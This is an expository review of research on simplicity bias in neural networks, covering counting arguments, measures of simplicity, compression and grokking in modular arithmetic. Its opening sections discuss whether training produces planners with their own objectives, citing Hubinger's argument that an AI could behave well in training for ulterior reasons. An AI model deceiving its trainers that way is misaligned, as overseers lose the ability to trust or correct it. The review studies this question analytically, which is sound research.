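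Ruthenis's point implies that networks trained on varied data are unlikely to rely on memorisation. It is less help in deciding whether they learn search or a good general rule, because the dead-end rule also solves new mazes. The pressure to generalise also extends only to features that vary in training. If every training maze has new walls but the cheese is always in the top-right corner, the network has to learn to handle new walls but doesn't have to learn to locate the cheese.

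### From a planner to an objective of its own

A planner needs an objective, but training tests only the results, so different objectives can earn the same reward. Hubinger and colleagues imagine mazes in which every door is red, so an AI that seeks doors and one that seeks red things are rewarded equally. Some people argue that a planner's objective will probably be dangerous, because many more objectives would lead an AI to behave well in training for ulterior reasons than sincerely.

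Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that by the same reasoning networks should memorize their training data, since far more functions fit that data and fail elsewhere than fit it and generalize. Because networks usually do generalize, Belrose and Pope conclude that counting functions is no guide to which ones training selects.

Hubinger replied that one should count programs, treated as infinite strings of bits. A program that fixes only the first n bits makes up 2⁻ⁿ of all strings, so a 10-bit rule has about a thousand times the share of a 20-bit memoriser, and this way of counting correctly predicts generalization. Hubinger argued that deception may also need few bits, because any long-term objective will do, and so took the absence of overfitting as a reason to expect deception. Belrose saw no reason why an argument about idealised computers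 should apply to neural networks. Hubinger granted that the biases of neural networks are not purely about simplicity.

The 2026 post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives such counts some weight, but less the further they are from how training works. It compares them to the problem of finding the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on how one picks the chord.

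## Which kind of simplicity training favours

The first premise of the compression argument is that, among solutions that perform well, training favours simple ones. The argument works only if "simple" means having short code, but researchers have mostly measured other things, such as the size of the weights or the regularity of the outputs. A solution can be simple in one of these senses and complex in another, so evidence about another kind of simplicity supports the premise only to the extent that that kind correlates with short code.

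### Five measures of simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros have a very low K, because a one-line loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a K of about a million bits, because no program that prints them is much shorter than the list itself. For a function f, K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes it. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) explains that switching to another programming language changes K by at most a constant. No algorithm can compute K in general, so experiments use stand-ins, such as the size of a compressed file.

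Two-part description length adds the bits that describe a model H to the bits that describe the data once the model is known:

total = L(H) + L(D given H), where L(D given H) = −Σ log₂ q(correct answer)

Here q is the probability that the model gives to each correct answer. Suppose 1,000 coin flips include 900 heads. A fair-coin model takes almost no bits to state, but the flips then take 1 bit each, for a total of about 1,000. A model that gives heads a 90% chance might take 10 bits to state, and the flips then take 469, for a total of 479. A model that lists every flip takes 1,000 bits to state, and the flips then take no more. The principle of minimum description length (MDL) picks the 90% model. However, the result depends on the code for H, and a neural network's weights can be encoded in many ways.

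Weight norm is the easiest measure of simplicity to compute. Weight decay uses the L2 penalty, Σw², and the L1 penalty is Σ|w|. A network with weights 3 and −4 has an L2 penalty of 25 and an L1 penalty of 7.

Parameter volume is the share of all possible weight settings that produce a given function, or one very close to it. It also converts into bits:

C = −log₂(volume of the settings that work / volume of all settings)

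If half of all settings work, it takes only 1 bit to specify one that does. Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks, describes how fast this region shrinks as the demands on accuracy grow. Let V(ε) be the volume of the settings whose loss is within ε of the best possible. For small ε, and leaving out a logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ≈ constant × ε^λ

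The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. In a model with two weights, each between −1 and 1, if the loss is w₁² + w₂², the good settings form a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is just w₁², the second weight is free and the good settings form a strip with area 4√ε, so λ = 1/2. At ε = 0.01, the disc fills 0.8% of the square and the strip fills 10%. At ε = 0.0001, the disc fills 0.008% and the strip fills 1%. A low learning coefficient therefore means a solution leaves many weights, or combinations of weights, free to vary.

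The last measure, running time, is the number of steps a program takes. Shaw and colleagues use a version of K restricted to programs that finish within set limits on steps and memory. A short program can print the first billion digits of π, but it takes a long time to run. An enormous program that contains the digits can look any of them up at once, so it is the only one of the two that qualifies when the limit on steps is tight.

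### Where the measures disagree

A small weight can hold a lot of information. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights 0.1 and 0.02234. As fractions they are 1/10 and 1117/50,000, so the smaller weight takes more bits to write down, yet its L2 penalty is about twenty times lower. In principle, a network could store a whole data set in the digits of one weight.

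For example, let 1 stand for "up" and 2 for "right", and store a route through a maze as the weight 0.01221121…, with one digit per move. The L2 penalty stays below 0.0002 however long the route is, while the description length grows with every move. The stored route is also complex when measured by parameter volume, because changing any digit spoils it, so very few settings work. Computers keep only a limited number of digits per weight, but a network with millions of small, precise weights can still memorise a great deal.

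Weights can also raise the norm without adding to C. If a neuron never fires, its outgoing weights have no effect on the output. Because they can take any value, they add nothing to C, but large ones still raise the norm.

K(f), like any measure of the function alone, does not depend on how a network computes that function. Furman (2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, gives the example of two networks that add numbers on a clock face, one using a memorized table of all the answers and the other using trigonometry. K(f) is the same for both because their outputs are identical, even though only the second contains a short procedure.

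### Simple functions in random networks

Some of the best evidence for a simplicity bias comes from untrained networks. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied networks with seven binary inputs and one binary output. Such a network has 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 bits describes everything it does. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ such strings. They set the weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function each network computed. They measured each function's complexity by how much a standard compression method, which relies on repeated patterns, could shorten its string.

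Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. Roughly, the probability of a function was

P(f) ∝ 2^(−K(f))

where K is the compression-based estimate. At the same time, the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. A particular 10-bit function is about a million times as likely as a particular 30-bit function, but there are about a million times as many 30-bit functions. The two effects cancel, so a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity, and the training data can settle which level is right.

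A slightly weaker bias would upset this balance. If the probability fell as 2^(−0.9K), the 100-bit functions would together be 512 times as likely as the 10-bit functions, and many of them would fit the training data by accident.

Mingard and colleagues tested this with networks whose bias can be varied. When neurons use an S-shaped curve called tanh as their fixed function σ, larger random starting weights weaken the bias. They trained strongly and weakly biased networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors on them, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly. The strongly biased networks did much better than the weakly biased ones when the target was simple, and both kinds did badly when it was complex. Even in the weakly biased networks, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but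 training tended to end at functions more complex than the target.

A Bayesian calculation, which multiplies a function's probability in random networks by how well it fits the data, also predicted fairly accurately how complex the trained networks' functions would be. This suggests much of the bias is present before gradient descent begins. Image classifiers showed similar patterns under a different measure of complexity, but those problems were too large for the full calculation.

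Fink (2026), in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, proves that adding layers to an idealised machine drives its outputs towards the distribution given by algorithmic probability, the chance that a random program produces a given output. This chance falls roughly as 2^(−K). At greater depth, the outputs collapse onto just "true" and "false". The result suggests mathematically why a bias towards simple outputs could arise without training, though practical networks need not behave like Fink's machine.

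The bias depends heavily on the network's architecture. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) also gave networks random weights, and scored the resulting functions by how compressible they were and how rapidly they varied. Networks with ReLU, a common σ that replaces negative values with zero, almost always computed simple, slowly varying functions. Two other standard components, residual connections and layer normalization, strengthened the bias. When tanh or a sine wave replaced ReLU, the functions became more complex with larger weights and, unlike in Fink's machine, with more layers. An untrained GPT-2, an early large language model, produced fairly compressible sequences, and replacing its σ changed how compressible they were.

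Teney and colleagues conclude that networks favour a particular level of complexity, which popular designs happen to set low. They then trained networks on a task where favouring low complexity was a handicap. The input was a list of whole numbers, and the label depended on where their sum fell in a repeating cycle. A shorter cycle makes the label flip more often but doesn't lengthen the program that computes it, since only one number in the program changes. ReLU networks solved the version with the longest cycle, but with the two shorter cycles they fitted the training data and failed on new inputs. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions once the researchers had tuned them towards more complex functions.

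The three versions have almost the same K, but the standard network still failed on two of them, so its bias was towards slowly varying functions and away from some very short programs. Finding a route through a maze resembles the two it failed on. Opening a single wall can change the best first move, so the correct moves may look irregular even when a short search procedure generates them. The compression argument is about this combination of complex behaviour and short code, and a preference for regular outputs could work against it.

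The optimizer matters too. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with Muon, which developers of some recent language models have adopted because it trains faster. Simplified networks trained with gradient descent learn the strongest pattern in the data first and then weaker ones in turn, so what they learn becomes more complex in stages. With a simplified version of Muon, they learn all the patterns at once.

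One experiment used seven input formats and seven output formats for the same small task, and trained networks on only 14 of the 49 combinations. The network trained by gradient descent learned the structure that the formats share and handled all 49. The network trained with simplified Muon fitted the training combinations just as well but did poorly on the rest. The experiments are small, but they suggest that results on gradient descent may not hold for models trained with other methods.

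### Double descent and the meaning of "simpler"

Hubinger argues that simplicity matters more as networks grow, even though a large network has room for complicated solutions. The argument rests on double descent, in which test error falls a second time once networks grow past the size just large enough to fit every training example. Beyond that size, all the networks fit the training data perfectly, so a better fit cannot explain why the larger ones do better on new data.

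In *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), Hubinger infers that the improvement comes from the biases of the training process. If those biases are roughly a preference for simplicity, the larger networks have found simpler solutions despite having more parameters. Hubinger doubts that their Kolmogorov complexity is lower, because the weights contain a lot of noise, but suspects that their "essential complexity" is. On this view, mesa-optimizers are compressed policies, so larger networks might be more likely to contain them.

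Double descent is evidence that larger networks can generalize better, but the argument's weak point is Hubinger's assumption that simplicity is the reason. Teney and colleagues found that adding neurons to each layer of a random network left its complexity unchanged, so the random networks give no direct support for a link between size and simplicity. A commenter also pointed out that double descent disappears if engineers stop training once performance on held-out data stops improving. In the commenter's view, larger networks have a wider choice of solutions and better biases, and both improve performance smoothly over the whole range of sizes.

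Another commenter objected that people use "simple" for two different properties, smoothness and having a short description. A curve that drifts in small random steps never jumps, but describing it takes a long list. A tall square wave can be described in one line, even though it jumps repeatedly. An L2 penalty makes a network smoother but doesn't shorten its description. Rounding the weights to a few allowed values does shorten it, but doesn't make the network smoother.

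The commenter accepted that smooth functions might often be compressible, but argued that mesa-optimizers and the functions that gradient descent finds could both be compressible without overlapping, just as cats and dogs are both mammals. This seems right, and the repeating-cycle task is a real case in which the two kinds of simplicity differ.

### Starting from a perfect solution

If weight penalties favoured short code, a network that started training at a short, perfect solution should stay there. Abudy and colleagues tested this on six formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. One consists of a's followed by the same number of b's. Another, Dyck-2, consists of correctly nested round and square brackets, so it includes ([]) but not ([)]. The network reads a string and predicts the next symbol. For Dyck-2 it needs the equivalent of a stack, a memory of which brackets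 are still open and in what order.

For each language, Abudy and colleagues had a small recurrent network (one that reuses the same weights at every symbol) whose predicted probabilities match the true ones. They compared an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty, no penalty beyond a generous size cap, and an MDL penalty. The MDL penalty counts the bits needed to write down the network's units, connections and weights, with each weight stored as a fraction.

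Gradient descent can't minimize the MDL penalty. Moving a weight from 0.1 to 0.1001 changes the fraction from 1/10 to 1001/10,000, so the number of bits jumps and there is no useful gradient. Abudy and colleagues instead used genetic search, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those that score well. They used it for all four conditions, so the penalties are compared under the same search method. Each run began with a perfect network among random ones, and the search could change both the weights and the structure. The table shows how far the selected network's test loss was above the theoretical optimum.

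| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Nested round brackets (Dyck-1) | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Nested round and square brackets (Dyck-2) | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Addition formulas | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| A fragment of English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

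On Dyck-2, both weight penalties did worse than no penalty. The network selected under L1 took 1,629 bits to describe, compared with 579 for the perfect network. It fitted the training strings better than the true probabilities do, which means it had learned chance patterns in the sample.

The MDL result for Dyck-2 is also slightly imperfect, because on this amount of data a shorter, slightly wrong network scores better than the correct one. The search found a network of only 327 bits. Encoding the training strings with it took 2,130 bits instead of 2,122, but the total fell from 2,701 to 2,457. When Abudy and colleagues fixed the structure and let the search change only weights and biases, the Dyck-2 gap was 0.0% with MDL, 2.8% with L1 and 11.2% with L2.

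They also ran gradient descent, without the MDL penalty, on the three languages for which they had suitable starting networks. These networks also drifted away from the perfect solutions, but not by much. On nested round brackets, the gap went from 0.8% to 1.0% with no penalty, 5.0% with L1 and 4.4% with L2. The number of bits needed to write down the weights rose from 148 to around 5,000 in all three cases. These runs used a single penalty strength, so a milder penalty might do less damage. Still, they are fairly strong evidence that weight decay is not a substitute for a preference for short descriptions, at least in small recurrent networks.

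Shaw and colleagues looked for a description-length penalty that gradient descent can use. They proved that such penalties exist for transformers and that, as the network grows and gains layers, the best achievable score comes within a constant of the best any two-part code could reach. In the version they tested, each weight has a range of likely values instead of an exact one, and weights that cluster around a few shared values take few bits.

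The test task was parity, deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Shaw and colleagues wrote a short program for this task and compiled it into transformer weights. When training started from these weights, the model part of the description took about 870 bits, and the network was right on every test string, including strings longer than any in training. Training with the same penalty from random weights ended at about 2.8 million bits. That network also got every training string right, but only 60.4% of the longer ones, not far above the 56.4% for a network trained without the penalty.

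So training missed a solution with a far better score. In a smaller network with a similar fault, the shared values had merged into a single cluster, which lengthened the description of the weights. Shaw and colleagues suggest this merging as one possible cause. Whatever the cause, even an explicit penalty on description length doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will reach a short solution.

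### Does compression go with generalization?

Minimum description length (MDL) theory implies that networks with shorter descriptions should do better on new data. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, tested this on 540 networks that sort small photographs into ten classes and 99 that sort them into a hundred. They measured how many bits each network needs while it learns, which avoided having to choose a code for the weights.

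They divide the training set into blocks, train on the first, and count the bits needed to encode the correct labels in the second. Then they train on the first two blocks and count the bits for the third, and so on. With ten classes, a blind guess takes 3.3 bits per label, while a network that gives the right label a 50% chance takes 1 bit. They then subtract the bits needed to encode the training labels with the fully trained network from the total. The difference, called the prequential regret, measures the extra bits that went into learning.

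The regret had a correlation above 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance on both sets of photographs. Some correlation is expected, because each block's labels are scored before the network trains on them, so the regret already includes small tests on unseen data. Yang and colleagues also proved that the average regret is at least as large as the average description length of the final weights. The proof assumes that the network fits its training labels closely and that many other sets of labels would have led to the same weights.

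This proof measures description length with an unusual code, which gives short descriptions to weights that the training process tends to produce. If a training process returned the same ten million weights whatever the labels were, those weights would have a description length of zero, even if no short program could print them. Because "short" here partly means "typical of this training process", the result supports a link between compression and generalization but can't show that training favours short programs.

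### From parameter volume to program length

Hubinger counts programs by letting the unused bits after a short program vary freely. Belrose saw no reason why this way of counting should apply to neural networks. In *From SLT to AIT*, Lucius Bushnaq looks for a reason in parameter volume, where weights that are free to vary correspond to the unused bits.

Bushnaq considers a Bayesian learner that starts with equal belief in every weight setting within some range and updates on each example. Let w be any setting that predicts the data well. Over n examples, the learner's total expected error is at most

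error of w + nε + C(w, ε)

where C is the number of bits given by the volume of settings whose predictions match those of w to within a tolerance ε. A larger ε makes the matching region bigger and lowers C, but adds to the middle term. The learner is therefore guaranteed to do well whenever some good predictor fills a large region. Standard singular learning theory assumes that new data resemble the training data. Bushnaq's version drops this assumption by requiring the match to hold for every input that the network might receive.

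This would support the compression argument only if each short program fills a large region of a real network's weight space. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for arbitrary architectures. Polynomials, for instance, have adjustable parameters but can't run general programs. It might hold for transformers that write out intermediate steps, but Bushnaq tried and failed to prove it. The difficulty is that the unused parts of a network are less free to vary than unused bits. If a neuron's bias is negative enough, the neuron never fires and its other weights can vary, but the bias itself has to stay negative.

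Even if the link holds, training may not favour short programs alone. Bushnaq has remarked that a preference for low learning coefficients seems to amount to a mixture of preferences for short programs and for fast ones. One plausible reason is how networks handle loops. A commenter on *Inductive biases stick around* noted that a simple feedforward network uses each weight once per forward pass, so every round of a loop needs its own weights. A transformer reuses weights across the words of its input, but only in parallel, so steps that must follow one another still need separate layers.

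Shaw and colleagues' calculations are consistent with this. If all layers share the same weights, a program's description need not grow with the number of steps, but without sharing, their bound on the description's length grows with the number of layers. A three-line search loop that runs fifty times could therefore need about fifty copies in the weights of an ordinary network, using weights that a faster method would leave free.

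Furman proposes a broader hypothesis that deep learning succeeds because it searches for simple programs built from reusable parts, and does this much more efficiently than any known method that tries programs directly. Most of the evidence comes from networks whose inner workings researchers have studied, such as an image classifier that recognizes cars by combining detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. Furman says such cases don't show that networks always work this way or that training has a consistent bias towards simplicity.

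A precise version is hard to state because programs change in discrete steps, while weights change continuously. On a smooth path from one program's weights to another's, there is no obvious point where the first program stops and the second begins. Furman hopes that singular learning theory can help, because a network can change its effective size gradually as neurons become inactive.

The second problem is explaining how gradient descent could find short programs. A pseudorandom function is a short program whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. A large enough network can contain one, and a Bayesian learner that considers every setting of the network's weights would find it from relatively little data. Gradient descent can't find it in any reasonable time, because a training method that could would also break standard cryptography. Mingard and colleagues found that Bayesian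 predictions roughly match trained networks on small problems, but the match can't hold for pseudorandom functions. Furman suggests that gradient descent may work well when simpler programs are steps toward more complex ones, so that training can build up a solution in stages.

### What the compression argument needs

The argument requires a measure of how simple the network's internal procedure is, because different procedures can compute the same function. The natural choice is the length of the procedure's description in operations the network can perform, where a loop counts once only if the architecture can reuse its weights. K(f), the Kolmogorov complexity of the function, ignores the procedure, and weight norm can be low even for a procedure that relies on memorisation. Parameter volume comes closest because it depends on how much of the network the procedure uses, but nobody has yet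 proved that it tracks program length in transformers.

The measured bias differs from this. There is good evidence that training common architectures with gradient descent favours regular functions over irregular ones that fit the same data. This can explain why a network learns a rule when it could have memorized random-looking answers. It gives much less reason to expect search, because a search procedure takes many steps and can produce irregular outputs even when it is short. Very short programs can solve parity and the repeating-cycle task, but standard training fitted the examples without finding those programs. Other networks do find a short procedure for clock arithmetic, a closely related task, if training continues long after they have fitted the examples.

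## How networks pass from memorising to a general rule

Clock arithmetic, or modular addition, adds two numbers and starts again from zero when the total passes the end of the dial. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 7 = 3. Researchers use larger dials, often with 97 or 113 positions, and train a small network to complete expressions of the form "a + b =". The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it isn't told that 8 comes after 7. It could memorise the sums in its training data or learn the rule. Because researchers know the rule exactly, they can check which it has done.

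### A late jump in accuracy

A dial with 113 positions has 113² = 12,769 possible sums. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on a random 30% of them, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training sum right, but its accuracy on the unseen sums stayed low for thousands of epochs (passes over the training sums). After around 10,000 epochs, that accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

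Grokking is a delayed jump from fitting only the training data to performing well on unseen data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*, in networks trained to fill in tables for many mathematical operations. Their main example is division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. The network was trained on half the table and fitted that half in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising before step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to do equally well on the other half.

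The delay depends on how easily the network can memorise. In one of Power and colleagues' tasks, when the training set held 25 to 30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data raised the typical time to generalise by 40 to 50%. Nanda and colleagues' network generalised at once when trained on 60% or more of the sums. A similar network learned to add five-digit numbers without delay if every example was new, but it grokked if it saw the same 700 examples repeatedly. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, removed the delay by changing only the input. They gave each number a random code of 14 binary digits, which made the sums harder to memorise, and training and test accuracy then rose together.

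### Adding by rotation

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It treats each number as a rotation and adds the angles:

1. It turns a into the angle wa and b into the angle wb, where w = 2πk/P. P is the number of positions on the dial and k is a whole number, the frequency. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine.
2. It combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:
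 cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
 sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.
4. It does this for several frequencies and adds up the scores.

For 8 + 7 on a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30°, so 8 becomes 240° and 7 becomes 210°. The cosine and sine of 240° are −0.5 and −0.87, and those of 210° are −0.87 and −0.5. The identities give a cosine of 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and a sine of 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The angle with that cosine and sine is 90°, which is the position of 3.

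One frequency gives the right answer only a narrow lead, since 2 and 4 are just 30° away. A second frequency separates them. With k = 5, each hour counts as 150°, and neighbouring hours end up far apart:

| Candidate answer | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

On the larger dial, the main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2. With only the frequency k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998.

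The evidence that the network computes this is unusually good. Nanda and colleagues split its output scores into frequencies and found that deleting any of the five made the loss much higher. Deleting all the others cut the loss by 70%, so they were mostly noise. Four more networks, trained from different random seeds, used the same algorithm, each with its own three or four frequencies.

### What changes before the jump

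Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it at earlier points in training. They computed the test loss with only the five key frequencies left in, and the training loss with only those frequencies taken out. Together with the ordinary losses, these measures divide the main run into three phases:

- Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400): the training loss falls, and the network makes no use of the key frequencies.
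- Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400): the ordinary training and test losses stay flat. But taking out the key frequencies hurts the training sums more and more, and keeping only those frequencies gives better answers on the test sums. The sum of the squared weights falls.
- Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000): the sum of the squared weights drops sharply as the memorised answers disappear, and the test loss suddenly falls.

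So the jump comes at the end of a gradual process. The network had a circuit that could add well before epoch 9,400, but the memorised part still outweighed it on new sums.

Gradual progress like this is surprising because an algorithm's steps are often useless without one another, a difficulty Hubinger and colleagues also raised about search. Training can sometimes produce them anyway. Nanda and colleagues discuss a clearer case than addition, in which a network has to continue a repeated stretch of a random sequence. One component records which symbol came just before each position, and another uses that record to find what followed the current symbol last time. Training produced both, although neither lowers the loss alone. Nanda and colleagues suspect that an untrained network already contains rough versions of many components, so some pairs work together slightly better than chance and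 training can strengthen them. Their explanation is speculative, and the example has only two parts.

### Why weight decay can favour the rule

Training keeps changing a network that already gets every training sum right because the loss is never exactly zero, according to *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023). The loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, but greater confidence usually takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. If the network contains two circuits that both answer correctly, training can lower the total of loss and weight penalty by strengthening the one that produces more confidence from the same weight norm. Varma and colleagues call that circuit more efficient.

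On this account, grokking has three conditions: the network has one circuit that generalises and another that memorises, the generalising circuit is more efficient, and it takes longer to learn. Varma and colleagues checked that these are enough by simulating a learner that could only strengthen or weaken two fixed lookup tables, one with correct answers to new cases and one with wrong answers. The learner grokked when all three conditions held. When they made the table with correct answers less efficient, the test loss never fell, and when both tables were equally quick to learn, the test loss fell without a delay.

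The memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because it has to store something for each new example, while the general circuit can stay as it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching a given confidence takes a sum of squared weights of 1,000 with the general circuit and 0.5 per training example with the memorising one. With 1,000 examples, the memorising circuit needs only 500, so it is more efficient. With 3,830 examples, it needs 1,915, so the general circuit is more efficient. The two are equal at 2,000 examples, the critical dataset size. Doubling the strength of weight decay would double the penalty on both circuits, so it would not change the critical size.

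Varma and colleagues tested four predictions on addition with 113 positions:

- Efficiency. They made networks that could only memorise by giving them random labels, and compared them with networks that relied almost entirely on the rotation algorithm. As the data grew, the memorising networks needed more weight norm for the same confidence, and the others did not. The results varied a lot between random seeds, and a few memorising networks were more efficient than the general ones.
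- Ungrokking. A network that has already grokked should return to memorising if training continues on too few examples. They trained networks on the full table, then on a small part of it. Below a certain size, test accuracy fell sharply from near perfect to near zero, although every remaining example was one the network had already seen.
- No effect from the strength of weight decay. The fall happened at the same size for every strength they tried.
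- Semi-grokking. Near the critical size, the two circuits might share control. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, at least six settled at middling accuracy after a delay, for instance 83%. The theory allowed this result but did not require it.

Ungrokking is the most informative of these. The network already had a correct rule that fitted all the remaining data, but training replaced it with a short table because the table now needed smaller weights. Whether training favours a rule or a table therefore depends on how many cases the table would have to cover, at least with weight decay on these tasks.

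Results from dials of other sizes mostly fit. With 401 positions, 30% of the table is about 48,000 sums, and Nanda and colleagues' networks found the rule immediately. With 53 positions, 30% is about 840 sums, and the networks did not generalise until the researchers made weight decay five times stronger. That seems to conflict with the prediction that the strength of weight decay doesn't matter, unless the stronger decay only sped up a change that would have come anyway.

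The account has two gaps. Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues' main example didn't use it. Varma and colleagues accept this and suggest that gradient descent may have a similar bias. They also point out that in modular addition a network can either memorise a table or learn the rule, with no methods in between. In language modelling, and presumably in chess, a network can use many partial methods, which differ in how efficient they are and how quickly they are learned. Heuristics are partial methods of this kind, so the experiments don't cover them.

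In a closely related account, Xander Davies, Lauro Langosco and David Krueger (2023) treat grokking and double descent as one phenomenon, in which training favours a general pattern but learns it slowly. The curves look alike. In Power and colleagues' division example, the loss on unseen data rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell a second time. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) disagree. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, they class double descent as a different kind of transition because of how it behaves in a simple linear model.

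### Compressing a network as it trains

Weight norm is a poor guide to description length. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, therefore measured how far they could compress a network at each stage of training. Compressing the raw weights shows almost nothing, because most of the file is random noise left over from the starting weights and from training. They removed the noise first:

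1. They replaced each table of weights with an approximation built from fewer independent patterns (a low-rank approximation).
2. They rounded the remaining numbers.
3. They checked that the loss had moved by less than a set tolerance, and rejected the version if it had moved further.
4. They compressed the result with bzip2, an ordinary file-compression program.

An automatic procedure tried many settings for the first two steps and kept the smallest file. The files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from simpler methods. Each file's size is an upper limit on the complexity of the simplified network, because the decompression program can reproduce the network from the file.

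DeMoss and colleagues trained small transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, using 20% or 30% of each operation's table as training data. When training included penalties, the networks' complexity rose as they memorised and fell as they generalised. Without penalties, complexity rose and stayed high, and the networks never generalised.

The tolerance in the main results was fairly loose. A change of 1 in the loss can cut the probability of a right answer from nearly 100% to about 37%, but the rise and fall also appeared at other tolerances. A more serious reservation is that the main penalty directly rewarded compressible weights, so some fall in file size is unsurprising. It combined weight decay with random noise in the weights and a term that discouraged using many independent patterns. Weight decay alone also produced grokking, but the networks were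 less compressible. Even the smallest files were too large for the standard formulas to guarantee anything about performance on unseen data.

Two other measures of complexity also fall as networks start to generalise. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, estimated how many different linear functions it would take to imitate a network, each covering part of the inputs. On three small tasks, this number fell steadily between memorising and generalising, and it had a simpler relationship to test loss than weight norm did. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic with 97 positions. They sorted its weights into four levels, so that shrinking all the weights together would not lower the estimate, and then scored small blocks of the sorted weights by how often tiny random programs produce such patterns. The estimated complexity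 dropped sharply as the network generalised. By the end, skipping the attention components in layers 16 to 31 barely reduced accuracy.

Of the work on grokking, these results come closest to measuring description length, and they support the idea that the general rule is a simpler solution than the memorised table. They don't show that training finds the most compact form of the rule. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the same periodic computation can occupy a few neurons or nearly all of them, depending on the learning rule. Changing the learning rule after grokking redistributed an existing circuit's outgoing weights without changing test accuracy.

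### Whether weight norm is the cause

The best-known argument that weight norm explains grokking is in *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022). Training loss plotted against weight norm typically looks like an L, and test loss looks like a U. A network with large weights can therefore fit the training data but do badly on new data until weight decay reduces the norm to the bottom of the U. Guided by this picture, Liu and colleagues produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) points out that Varma and colleagues put the steps in the opposite order. In their account, the efficient circuit forms first, and the norm can then fall without harming accuracy.

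In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) replaced weight decay with a penalty that favours either zero weights (L1) or low-rank weight matrices. Networks still grokked on modular addition, and their ordinary (Euclidean) weight norm could grow while they generalised. In their analysis, the network first fits the training data with weights close to their starting values, and a weak penalty then slowly moves it towards solutions with the property the penalty favours. The network generalises if a solution with that property also generalises. Nanda and colleagues had found no grokking with L1, but they used penalty strengths of 1 to 100, while Notsawo and colleagues' result is about small penalties.

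Prieto and colleagues produced grokking with no penalty, and traced the usual failure of such runs to rounding errors. Once a network gets every training sum right, the easiest way to lower the loss is to keep scaling up all its output scores, which doesn't change its answers. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding anything much smaller than 2⁻²³ to 1 leaves exactly 1. So once the right answer's score leads the others by more than about 16, the computer rounds its probability to 1 and the loss to zero, the correct answer no longer contributes to the update, and learning stops. When they replaced the function that turns scores into probabilities with one that grows more slowly, networks grokked on three common tasks while their weight norm rose substantially. When they instead removed the part of each update that only scales up the scores, networks generalised without the long delay.

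The unpenalised networks in DeMoss and colleagues' experiments may have stayed complex because the rounding problem had stopped their learning, rather than because nothing favoured a simpler solution. DeMoss and colleagues used the same kind of task but trained on a smaller share of the table, and Prieto and colleagues found that the rounding problem arises earlier when there is less data.

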